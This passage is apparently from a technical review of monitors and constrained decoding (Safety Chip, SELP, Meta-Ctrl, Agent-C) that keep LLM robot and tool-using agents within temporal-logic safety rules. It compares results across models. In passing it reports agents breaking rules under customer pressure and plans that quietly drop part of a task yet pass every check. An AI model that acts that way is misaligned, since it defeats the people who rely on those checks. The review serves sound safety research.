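Raman and colleagues tried three kinds of message. The shortest was "Task Failed". A longer one also named the action and the object, and the longest added the reason, in the form "I cannot … because …". In the first version of their paper, the three performed almost equally well.

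A later version, which included tests with a real robot, found a larger difference. Across twelve combinations of task and setting, 75% of plans were executable when the message reported only the failure and 100% when it also gave the reason. A comparison method with no messages, which worked down a ranked list of alternative actions, also reached 75%, but it needed about thirteen corrections per plan, while the methods with messages needed about two. In one example, Raman and colleagues found that a message shifted the model's probabilities toward actions that would fix the problem, an effect that Safety Chip relies on.

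### Does the content of the message matter?

Stechly and colleagues doubt that explanations account for most of the improvement from re-prompting. Their test problems included Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks, and a version of it with disguised names, in which an action might be called "succumb". They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each type and checked its answers with a reliable external program. Some runs repeated the original prompt until an answer passed. Others added a message after each failure, for up to fifteen rounds.

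| Method | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld | Graph coloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| 15 attempts with the same prompt | 68% | 9% | 40% |
| Message that the answer was wrong | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Message with the first error | 87% | 8% | 37% |
| Message with every error | 83% | 6% | 34% |

In graph coloring and disguised Blocksworld, repeating the same prompt worked about as well as any feedback message. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a reliable checker. Repeating the prompt also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

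Ordinary Blocksworld, the test that most resembles household planning, is the exception. Naming the first error raised the success rate to 87%, while saying only that the answer was wrong did worse than giving no message. The benefit disappeared when the names were disguised, although the puzzles were of the same kind. Explanations may help mainly when the model can connect them to what it already knows about the actions. If so, they would be more likely to help household robots, whose actions have ordinary English names.

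Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *INPROVF* that feedback clearly helped on robot problems. Their system handles unexpected events, such as an obstacle that moves into the robot's path. OpenAI's o1-preview proposed new skills for the robot, and formal tools checked whether the robot could then complete its tasks without breaking its constraints. With feedback from those tools, 35 of 36 runs succeeded, compared with 26 when the model could try again but received no feedback. Here a program wrote the feedback, for example by naming a new skill that would put the robot in the same place as a traffic cone.

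### What the loop guarantees

If the formula and the transition model are correct, the robot never carries out a forbidden action. This holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the monitor checks each new proposal the same way it checked the first. Yang and colleagues report in an early version of their paper that Safety Chip never executed an unsafe action, whether or not it completed the task.

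The planner may never propose an allowed action. In those early tests, Safety Chip failed only when the model never produced a safe action, either because it reasoned badly or because the explanation was poor. Lim and colleagues saw a similar limit with GPT-5, a much newer model. In their smallest scenario, with two robots and two rules, the system needed 1.8 repairs on average. With four robots and four rules, it needed 3.9, and the resulting plans still satisfied only 86% of the rules.

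The monitor may also allow useless actions. If the robot still has to go to the television, the planner could send it back and forth between the kitchen and the bedroom forever, and the monitor would intervene only if the planner wrote DONE.

Corrections can remove part of the task. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes an instruction to drive two trucks to their targets in parallel. After receiving reports of a possible collision, a language model may send one truck after the other instead. The new plan is safe, and it passes every check because driving in parallel isn't one of the checker's constraints.

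A monitor would be more useful if it could construct a good alternative itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement systems for language-model agents, found none that generates new steps that satisfy all the constraints and still lead to the goal. Plan-repair algorithms can make small changes to a failing plan, but they need the plan in a formal notation, and language models usually write theirs in English. Re-prompting avoids having to translate the plan because the language model searches for the alternative.

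## How well does re-prompting work?

With correct formulas, Safety Chip kept every rule in its main experiments and still completed 98% of its tasks. Yang and colleagues got these results in 2023 with GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), first in VirtualHome and then on a real robot. They mainly compared Safety Chip with the same planner with the rules in its prompt and no monitor.

### Household tasks in simulation

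The simulated tests used 20 household tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge. Each task had five rules, and the robot could complete the task while obeying all of them. Yang and colleagues increased the number of rules in force from one to five.

In one set of experiments, "Four Room", the rules concern only which rooms the robot enters. For the salmon task, the robot must enter the bathroom before the kitchen, visit the living room at some point after the kitchen, and enter the kitchen no more than twice. In the other set, "Mobile Manipulation", the rules also cover objects. A robot on its way to the toilet must put an apple in the fridge at some point after entering the bathroom, and if it opens the fridge, it must later close it.

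A run counted as successful if it ended in the goal state and the simulator could execute the plan. It counted as safe if the robot never entered an invalid state of the automaton. A run could therefore meet either criterion without meeting the other.

A language model translated the English rules into LTL, and Yang and colleagues tested the monitor with both the raw translations and formulas that experts had checked. The experts also rewrote the English rules to match the checked formulas, which gave the planner without a monitor a more precise prompt.

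| Planner | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Manipulation: success | Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules in prompt, no monitor | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in prompt, expert wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

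Yang and colleagues don't state how many runs each figure covers. Every percentage is an even number, which would fit 50 runs per condition, for example ten tasks each tried with five different numbers of rules. In that case, the difference between 98% and 100% would be one run.

Without the rules in its prompt, the planner satisfied them by chance in about a third of its runs. Adding them raised the safety rate only to 56%. Expert wording made little difference, so ambiguous English was probably not the main problem. The monitor's advantage was largest when many rules applied at once.

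Newer models follow written rules much better, judging by the GPT-5.5 results from Zhan and colleagues. Their tasks were different, but a monitor probably has far fewer violations to prevent now than in 2023.

### What the monitor added

The 100% safety rate was nearly guaranteed, because Yang and colleagues scored safety with the same kind of automaton that the monitor uses to reject actions. The rate shows that the software worked as designed, but not how well GPT-4 responds to explanations.

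The success rate is more informative than the violation rate, because a monitor can also prevent violations by stopping the robot. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that halts at the first violation and rejects every later action.

The results for the planner without rules give a rough idea of how a halting monitor would have done in VirtualHome. That planner broke a rule in 62% of the Four Room runs and 70% of the manipulation runs. If a monitor had halted those runs, at most 38% of the Four Room tasks and 30% of the manipulation tasks could have ended both complete and safe. With re-prompting, 98% of the tasks in each set did.

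The monitor's advantage depends on whether its formulas have been checked. With unchecked formulas, the monitored planner succeeded in 76% of the Four Room runs and was safe in 84%. Yang and colleagues don't report what share of runs were both successful and safe, but it must be between 60% and 76%. The planner with rules in its prompt succeeded in every run and was safe in 56%. The monitor's advantage could therefore have been as small as four percentage points, or two runs out of 50. It was larger on the manipulation tasks, where at least 82% of the monitored planner's runs were both successful and safe, compared with 56% for the planner with rules in its prompt.

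Mistranslated rules caused the lower success rate, because a monitor enforces whatever its formulas require, even when this conflicts with the task.

The planner without rules succeeded slightly less often than the planners given rules. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rules may contain information that helps with the task, which is possible, since a rule about the fridge also indicates that the fridge matters. But if there were 50 runs per condition, the difference is only one to five runs, so it could be due to chance.

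### Trials on a real robot

Yang and colleagues then tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. The robot performed two tasks, twice each. One was the book delivery described in the previous section. The researchers progressively added rules to each task, up to a total of ten per task.

This time they also tested Code as Policies, which writes a whole program at once.

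| Method | Success | Safety | Safety with fewer than five rules | Safety with more than five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| Rules in prompt | 98% | 34% | 75% | 0% |
| Safety Chip | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With more than five rules, the planner that had them only in its prompt broke at least one in every run. It still completed nearly all its tasks, so checking only whether the book had reached the shelf would have missed the broken rules. The figures for this planner are slightly inconsistent, since 75% and 0% would average 37.5% if both halves had the same number of runs, but the decline is too large for this to matter.

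If the robot tried every number of rules from one to ten, each method had 40 runs. These runs covered only two tasks, and at temperature zero the second run of each task would have been much like the first. The trials show that the system can work on a real robot, but they can't be used to reliably estimate the failure rate for other tasks.

The comparison with Code as Policies is also uneven. The other two planners received feedback from a precondition checker, for example that the robot had to be near the mail to pick it up. Code as Policies had no such feedback, which may explain much of its low success rate.

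Code as Policies did better when there were many rules, possibly because its prompt contained five solved examples in which a program obeyed rules, including one with five rules at once. The planner with rules in its prompt had only one solved example, with no rules.

In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The other two methods tried to complete it anyway and broke the rules, while Safety Chip stopped without entering an unsafe state.

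### Weaknesses in the design

Every VirtualHome task came with a solved example containing the exact sequence of actions needed, under a slightly reworded instruction. Yang and colleagues included it so that the results would depend on how well the planner reasoned about rules, not on whether it could work out the task. The 98% success rate therefore shows that GPT-4 could adapt a correct plan when the monitor flagged a violation. A planner that had to find the plan itself would probably succeed less often.

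The solved examples may also have made the planner with rules in its prompt look worse, because GPT-4 tended to copy the examples even where they broke a rule. The monitor could correct this mistake, but this planner ran without one.

The monitor also had better information. It took the locations and states of objects from the simulator, so it did not have to interpret camera images. On Spot, its error messages also included duties that arose from places the robot had only passed, such as the hallway. All three methods had access to the robot's route planner, but Yang and colleagues do not describe telling the unmonitored language model where the robot had been. Some of that model's violations may have come from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

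One useful comparison missing from the experiments is with a monitor that rejects an action and calls the planner again without an explanation. Yang and colleagues argue that this would fail, but they didn't test it. At any temperature above zero, some retries would produce an allowed action, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the explanations improve on simply retrying.

The other missing condition is a planner with both the rules in its prompt and a monitor. Yang and colleagues expected a long list of rules to distract the planner, but the planner with rules in its prompt still completed 96% to 100% of its tasks in VirtualHome. If the monitored planner had also had the rules in its prompt, it might have needed fewer corrections and been just as safe.

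### When a correction makes things worse

Later research tested more directly whether models use corrections well. In *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of handling a wrong answer. One was to tell the model that its answer contained errors and ask for a new one. The other was to discard the answer and run the original prompt again.

Tests on six small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and three sets of mathematics and programming problems compared telling a model about its errors with running the original prompt again. Running the original prompt again did better in all 18 combinations. On grade-school mathematics, for example, Llama2-13B got 30.3% right at first, 35.9% after being told about its errors, and 45.5% after running the original prompt again.

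Li and colleagues think that correction prompts can pull a model away from a line of reasoning that would have worked. The wrong answer also remains in the prompt, where it can influence the next attempt. Stechly and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 did worse when told only that its answer was wrong than when the prompt was repeated.

Safety Chip also leaves rejected actions in the prompt, followed by error messages, but these messages contain much more information than those in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which gave no reason for the error. Larger models are also generally better at following instructions. A monitor could instead delete the rejected action and keep only the rule it broke.

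### When the model already knows the rules

Even a correct explanation may help only a little. In *CARL*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o its earlier failed attempts and reasons for the failures from a solver or an automatic evaluator. They tested it on Blocksworld and on TravelPlanner, where the model plans a trip within a budget and other limits.

GPT-4o solved 42.4% of the Blocksworld problems without feedback and 52.0% with it. On TravelPlanner, its success rate rose from 7.8% to 11.7%, or about seven more plans out of 180. General advice written by people worked almost as well on Blocksworld, at 51.4%, but yielded only 8.3% on TravelPlanner.

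This feedback covered whole plans that had already failed, whereas Safety Chip rejects one action at a time. A model that receives a list of mistakes still has to write a complete new plan and can make different mistakes in it. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o satisfied 84.7% of the individual common-sense requirements, but only 31.1% of its plans satisfied all of them. Checking each action avoids part of this difficulty because the model keeps the correct steps.

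GPT-4o is now an old model, and Blocksworld is no longer a hard test for models trained to reason at length. In the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 solved about 98% of its problems without any feedback. On TravelPlanner, however, they scored 10.0% and 12.2%, little better than GPT-4o.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) tested feedback on individual actions. One task was to find a route between two rooms on an 8-by-8 grid without walking through walls. DeepSeek V3 produced a valid route 48% of the time when it alternated between reasoning and choosing actions. When a reliable checker also assessed each proposed action, the rate rose to 55%. In Blocksworld, the share of valid plans rose from 46% to 51%, and in a harder maze it stayed at 6%.

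The checker evidently didn't block every invalid action, since nearly half of the grid routes still contained one. A monitor like Safety Chip would have rejected those actions even if the model responded badly to the feedback. The small gains suggest that the monitor would often have to reject several proposals before the model found a legal move.

Kumar and Cohen got much better results by collecting corrections beforehand. Their method works as follows:

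1. The model solves practice problems and writes out each step of its reasoning in a fixed format.
2. A program finds the first illegal action and works out the correct answer for that step, for example that the only legal moves from a certain cell are north and south.
3. The program adds the question and its correct answer to the prompt as a short example.
4. After 60 practice problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model solves new problems without a checker.

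With these examples, 89% of the grid routes and 68% of the Blocksworld plans were valid. Part of the Blocksworld result came from the fixed format, with which the model reached 50% before receiving any corrections. On the grid, the format alone gave 40%, so the corrections more than doubled the share of valid routes.

This could suit a household whose rules rarely change. The planner could practice in a simulator, and its prompt could then include the corrections it needed most often. It would still need a monitor, because 89% is far from a guarantee.

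Unlike a typical error message, the examples also state what the model should have done. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor for software agents that similarly returns an error listing the available actions when it blocks a call. In the paper's worked example, the model tries to skip a required check, receives the list, and corrects itself within two steps. A robot monitor could build such a list by running every possible action through the automaton, but with 105 objects in a home, the list could become very long.

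Re-prompting helps less when the corrections contain errors. In Kumar and Cohen's maze test, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced valid routes 57% of the time when a program supplied reliable corrections, but 35% of the time when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections. Safety Chip also uses a language model to write its explanations, and one explanation in the book delivery left out a duty that was already due.

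### Feedback on robot plans

*Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies plans that a robot can't carry out, such as picking up a ball in another room. The tasks were moving balls between rooms, stacking blocks and distributing ingredients among pots. The planner could revise its plan up to ten times.

One study compared a rule-based checker with two methods in which the language model checks its own plan. In the simpler method, the model judges directly whether an action is possible. In the other, called inverse prompting, the model also works out how to undo the action and checks whether undoing it would restore the original situation.

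Suppose the robot is in room 1 and the plan is to pick up a ball in room 2. The model predicts that the robot will then be in room 2, holding the ball. Undoing the action puts the ball back but leaves the robot in room 2 instead of room 1, where it started. This difference shows that the robot was in the wrong room, and that becomes the feedback. In the same case, the simpler method wrongly identified the ball's position as the problem.

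| Model | No check | Simple self-check | Rule-based checker | Inverse prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 61% | 70% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 72% | 89% | 89% |

Each figure is an average over 120 problems. The rule-based checker, the closest match to an automaton, improved the success rate by 16 points with one model and 30 with the other. Inverse prompting solved about ten more problems than the checker with GPT-4o-mini, mostly on the ball task, and tied with it on Gemini. Lee and colleagues believe inverse prompting's feedback was easier to interpret than the checker's predefined messages. The planner's temperature also rose with each revision, so some of the improvement in every column may come from more varied plans.

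Self-checking is still too unreliable to enforce safety rules. Even with inverse prompting, only 67% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments about whether a plan would work were correct, and 88% of Gemini's. In tests with a real robot arm, the simpler self-check approved impossible actions, and the arm hit blocks in one case and a mushroom in another.

*SafeMind* (2025) has a language model check a robot's actions against safety constraints. If an action fails, the model also decides whether the fault lies with the planner or with the component that turns the plan into detailed actions, so that the right one tries again. That diagnosis could be useful even if an automaton decided whether to reject the action.

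Models that plan well can still benefit from feedback. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) used a symbolic checker to correct Blocksworld plans. The share of feasible plans rose from 55.0% to 69.5% with GPT-4o, from 80.2% to 94.7% with Claude 3.5, and from 94% to 100% with DeepSeek-R1. Some of these gains could have come from the extra attempts, because the experiment did not test retries without feedback.

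### Tests with newer models

None of these later studies repeats the Safety Chip comparison with a current model and a monitor that rejects individual actions for breaking household safety rules. Two papers from October 2026 come closest. Both tested how much feedback helps beyond simply retrying, though they used simulated tasks and checked complete plans or controllers rather than individual actions.

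In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that must visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 30% chance of slipping sideways. A language model writes general instructions for choosing moves, and a checker calculates whether they make the robot reliable enough. If they don't, the model receives a report on the situations where the robot is most likely to fail, with the instruction responsible and the risk of each possible move. The report doesn't reveal the best move.

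With Claude Haiku 5.5, the instructions passed the check on 91.3% of new random maps when the model had received these reports, and on 77.0% when it had started afresh each time. Each method used about 56 model calls per set of practice maps. A single attempt reached 76.2%, so starting afresh added almost nothing. On maps with a common layout, fresh attempts helped more, raising the pass rate from 43.1% to 75.0%, while the reports raised it to 89.4%.

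*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* compared detailed failure reports with a message saying only that an error had occurred. The reports named the constraint that a plan had violated and the tasks under way at the time. In one of its seven scenarios, robot arms and mobile carriers had to stack blocks into towers under various constraints. Each model had 20 runs with each type of feedback:

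| Model | No replanning | Error notice only | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60% | 75% | 85% |

For GPT-5, the bare error notice led to one more success in 20 runs, and the detailed report to eight more. Qwen benefited more from simply trying again. Across all seven scenarios, detailed reports gave every model its highest success rate, at 87.9% for GPT-5, 81.4% for Qwen and 76.4% for DeepSeek.

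The scenario most like the household rules was adapted from the drone tasks of Wu and colleagues, which restrict the order in which drones visit rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of its runs there, even with detailed reports. One report is not always enough. In another scenario, two trucks would have collided. After the first report, the model sent one truck on a detour of about 37 meters, but at one meter per second it would have missed its 20-second deadline. After a second report, the model found 20-meter routes that kept the trucks apart.

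The reports in these two studies contained information that the model couldn't easily have worked out from its prompt, such as the probability of a collision. In the experiments where feedback helped least, the model usually already had all the rules but failed to apply them. Safety Chip is more like the two studies, because its planner receives a rule only when an error message mentions it. Its explanations will therefore probably help more than the puzzle results suggest, but part of that benefit might disappear if the planner had the rules from the start.

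## How is a rule enforced while the model is still generating?

Constrained decoding leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's output probabilities. Most of its uses have nothing to do with robots. Programmers use it to make a model write valid JSON, a standard text format for data, or correct requests to a web service. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the usual procedure, which repeats for every token:

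1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. A checker tests whether the text so far, with that token added, still fits the constraints.
3. The checker returns a mask, which has a 1 for every permitted token and a 0 for every forbidden one.
4. The decoder sets the forbidden tokens to zero, rescales the rest and samples the next token.

If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$ and $m(x)$ is its entry in the mask, the new probability is

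$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,m(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,m(x).$$

$Z$ is the total probability the model had already given to the permitted tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may be longer than five letters. After "north", the decoder has to exclude "ern" and "east", leaving only tokens that end the word.

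Maninger and colleagues generated their constraints automatically from the published descriptions of web services. With these constraints, the models they tested produced no illegal addresses, methods or arguments. On a set of synthetic tasks, the number of correct requests more than doubled on average.

A household rule may forbid an action at one step and permit it at the next, whereas a description of a web service applies equally to every request. A robot's decoder therefore also needs the automaton and its current state.

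### Whole actions and fragments of words

Suppose the rule is "never pick up the kitchen knife" and the model has generated "grab". The next token might be "kitchen", which doesn't break the rule by itself. The command could still become "grab kitchen knife", which is forbidden, or "grab kitchen towel", which is allowed.

*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining model output, defines text as "completable" if at least one continuation of it satisfies the constraint. The decoder keeps the text completable after every token. This test is much like the dead-state test, but it applies to unfinished text. For a robot, the two tests combine, so a token passes if it can still become part of an action that leads to a live state. "Kitchen" passes because "towel" can follow it, and the decoder blocks "knife" one token later.

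Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* that many earlier methods assume the formulas refer directly to the generated tokens. That is reasonable for ordinary text, but rules for a robot refer to situations and actions that each take several tokens to write.

The most direct solution is to run every possible action through the automaton before each step and permit only tokens that begin or continue an allowed action. In the household that Yang and colleagues used, eleven actions and 105 objects give 1,155 combinations, not counting actions that involve two objects. Looking up that many transitions is quick, but it is harder to predict the effects of every action, including the route of every walk, when the robot will carry out only one of them.

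Another solution is to compile the format and the rules into one large automaton that reads tokens. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that the automaton for a typical VirtualHome task would have 350 million states, and that their decoding method would need 107 terabytes of memory to use it.

Meta-Ctrl avoids this by keeping two separate automata. The first reads tokens and checks only the format, such as whether an action has the right number of arguments. When an action is complete, a parser turns it into a single symbol, such as GRAB(mouse), which the second automaton checks against the rules. Together they have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes. Keeping them separate saves space because their sizes are added instead of multiplied. For example, automata with 50,000 and 7,000 states have 57,000 in total, but combining them into one could take 350 million.

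The two automata still have to work together in the middle of an action. For each token that the model might write next, Meta-Ctrl estimates the chance that the resulting text will lead to a lawful plan:

$$P(\text{lawful} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{text}) \cdot P(\text{valid format} \mid \text{text}, a) \cdot P(\text{rules kept} \mid \text{actions so far}, a)$$

Here $a$ stands for each action that the unfinished text could become. The decoder multiplies the token's original probability by this estimate and rescales.

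Suppose that after "grab" the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.60 and "apple" 0.40, and that "kitchen" is followed by the forbidden word "knife" nine times in ten and otherwise by "towel". If the format is always valid and every other choice can lead to a plan that follows the rule, the weight of "kitchen" falls to 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06. After rescaling, the robot grabs the towel 13% of the time and the apple 87% of the time. A simple mask would leave "kitchen" at 0.60 and then block "knife", so the robot would grab the towel 60% of the time.

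The last factor in the formula depends on the rest of the plan, which the language model hasn't written yet, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues estimate it with a small statistical model trained on the language model's outputs. A poor estimate can change which permitted action is chosen, but it can't allow a forbidden one, because an action always gets zero if no continuation of it would obey the rule.

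Their constraints cover preconditions, the goal and the order of actions. On one set of VirtualHome tasks, these constraints raised the success rate of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 21.3% to 90.4%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 65.2% without constraints. But a simple search through the same automaton, without a language model, reached 83.8%, so the constraints contained most of the solution. On a real robot arm, all 60 plans generated with constraints were valid, compared with three of 60 from the same kind of model without them. The arm completed 51 of the 60 tasks, and the failures came from vision and grasping.

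### The loop in SELP

SELP, the planner that Wu and colleagues built at Purdue University, lets the model finish an action before checking it. The model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they trained further on plans that were both lawful and fast. Its prompt contains the rules in English. The automaton comes from a formula that another model translates from the same English, with a majority vote among many attempts. At each step of the plan, the system works as follows:

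1. The model receives a description of the surroundings, the task and the actions accepted so far, and it writes one complete action.
2. The program advances the automaton by that action.
3. If the new state is dead, the program sets the action's probability to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples again from the same step.
4. If the new state is live, the program adds the action to the plan and moves on.

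In the landmark example, the model first samples landmark A. A leads to a dead state, so the program removes it and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.25.

| Destination | Original probability | After the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Landmark B | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Landmark D | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The model's next sample is landmark B, and the automaton accepts it.

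Wu and colleagues describe this as masking out unsafe actions, which may suggest that the program identifies all of them before the model chooses. In fact it identifies a forbidden action only when the model proposes it. SELP therefore rejects proposals, just as Safety Chip does, but instead of adding an explanation to the prompt, it excludes the rejected action from the next draw:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{context}, \text{history}) \;\longrightarrow\; P(\text{action} \mid \text{context}, \text{history}, \text{action} \notin R)$$

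$R$ is the set of actions that the program has already rejected at this step.

Statisticians know this procedure as adaptive rejection sampling. Lipkin and colleagues explain that it selects each permitted token with exactly the same probability as a full mask would, but checks only the tokens it draws. This can save many checks, since a model's vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens. It also suits checkers that can only accept or reject one candidate at a time. Their version runs faster with models that already tend to satisfy the constraint, so a planner that rarely breaks a rule would rarely need a second draw.

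The average number of proposals is

$$1 + \sum_{x \text{ forbidden}} \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + Z}.$$

In the landmark example, if only A is forbidden, this gives an average of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 draws, compared with four for repeating the same prompt and two for explained retries. SELP's second draw also takes much less computation than a new call, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

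Wu and colleagues don't explain how the program removes an action whose name spans several tokens, unlike "landmark A" in their illustration. If "kitchen knife" and "kitchen towel" are the only options that start with "kitchen", blocking the knife by setting the probability of its first token to zero would also remove the towel. Setting only the last token's probability to zero would transfer all the knife's probability to the towel.

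*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) solves this by recording each rejected continuation in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. The decoder then subtracts the rejected text's probability from the branches that lead to it. After the model proposes the knife once, "kitchen" would drop from 0.60 to 0.06 before rescaling, the same weight as in Meta-Ctrl. Meta-Ctrl calculates that weight before the model proposes anything, while the method by Parys and colleagues corrects the probabilities after each rejection.

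### A correction that the model cannot read

Because SELP removes each rejected action, the model can't propose the same one twice at the same step. In a twelve-room building, it needs at most twelve proposals to find a permitted room, if there is one. The loop works even at temperature zero, because SELP moves on to the model's next choice.

The rejected action also never enters the prompt, so it can't influence later attempts in the way Li and colleagues suspected. The planner receives no explanation either, so a poor one can't mislead it.

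But the model gets no information from the rejection, which excludes landmark A for one step only. If the second draw is landmark D instead of B, the rule still forbids A, and the model may well give A a high probability again at the next step. The program will reject it again, as often as necessary. By contrast, a Safety Chip error message would still be in the prompt.

Unlike Safety Chip's planner, SELP's has the rules in its prompt from the start. In the example, the model still gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, even though the prompt contains the rule against it. Removing A corrects the choice but not whatever led the model to misapply the rule.

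Duties show the difference more clearly. In the book delivery, Safety Chip's planner tried to stop after nine actions, and the error message mentioned the television and the mail. A decoder could instead set the probability of DONE to zero. This would force the model to continue, but the remaining actions would keep their relative probabilities, and no error message would mention the television or the mail. The model might still infer what was missing if the rules were in its prompt.

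Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SELP has no feedback mechanism. They suggest generating a new plan if it fails to produce a safe one.

### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that use software tools. Its system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against rules about the whole session. Under one rule, a customer-service agent must not look up an order until it has identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer.

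The second half of this rule is awkward to express for an automaton that reads true-or-false propositions, because it would need a separate proposition for every pair of customer and order. Agent-C therefore translates its rules into first-order logic, which can refer to "any order" and "the customer who owns it". First-order logic can also express duties, such as "if you open a file, close that same file later". This rule has the same form as the fridge rule, but it covers every file.

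Agent-C calls a solver instead of looking up a transition. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It receives the rules, the past calls and the proposed call. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call, just as SELP rejects an action that leads to a dead state. A duty can stay pending until the agent tries to end the session. The solver then checks whether the rules allow the agent to stop.

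With an open model, the check takes place inside the generation process:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time.
2. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, the program deletes only that argument, and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, the solver checks it.
4. If the call breaks a rule, the program deletes it back to the tool's name and samples another, with penalties that make the same violation less likely.
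5. If the model uses up its attempts, the program adds an error message with possible reasons to the prompt.

Deleting part of the output in this way is called backtracking. It saves work because the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt or any text before the deleted part. Like SELP, Agent-C usually rejects a proposal after the model has written it, but it can also fall back on giving the model an error message, which is close to re-prompting.

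Agent-C can't backtrack with closed models, because backtracking requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens and commercial providers don't reveal them. Instead, after a rejection, it sends the entire prompt again and checks the new call from the beginning. Its results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore measure repeated prompting, not constrained decoding.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Agents with Agent-C followed the encoded rules in every run. As with Safety Chip, the design nearly guarantees this. The share of tasks that an agent completed without breaking a rule is more informative:

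| Model | Method in Agent-C | Retail: model alone | Retail: with Agent-C | Airline: model alone | Airline: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Backtracking | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Backtracking | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repeated prompting | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Repeated prompting | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

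The small open models gained the most from Agent-C, largely because they broke the rules so often without it. On its own, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in only 23.5% of retail tasks, compared with 93.0% for Sonnet. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 listing for *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower baselines for the closed models, 77.4% for Sonnet and 83.7% for GPT-5. Those averages appear to include the airline tasks and another 34 tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. In the retail half of those 34 tasks, Sonnet did what the customer wanted 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

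Agent-C didn't always complete the most tasks. On the airline set with Qwen3-32B, a competing rule checker called AgentSpec completed 38.7% of tasks, about three percentage points more than Agent-C, although the agent using AgentSpec broke the rules in a fifth of the runs. With the same model, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without any checks.

Kamath and colleagues also ran both versions of Agent-C on Qwen3-8B, with the same rules and solver. This isolates the effect of backtracking much better than comparing two separate systems could.

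| | Retail: backtracking | Retail: repeated prompting | Airline: backtracking | Airline: repeated prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed within the rules | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens per model call | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens per model call | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Both versions followed every rule. Backtracking completed about six more of the 115 retail tasks and one more of the 50 airline tasks, so the evidence that it completes more tasks is modest. The reduction in token use is clearer. On the airline tasks, backtracking used 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens.

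The comparison doesn't show how decoding-time enforcement would perform against Safety Chip, because the repeated prompts don't explain the rejection until the attempts run out. Kamath and colleagues ran the Qwen models at temperature zero, where repeating an identical prompt would usually produce the same rejected call. The error message may therefore account for many of the recoveries in the version without backtracking.

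### Access to a closed model's probabilities

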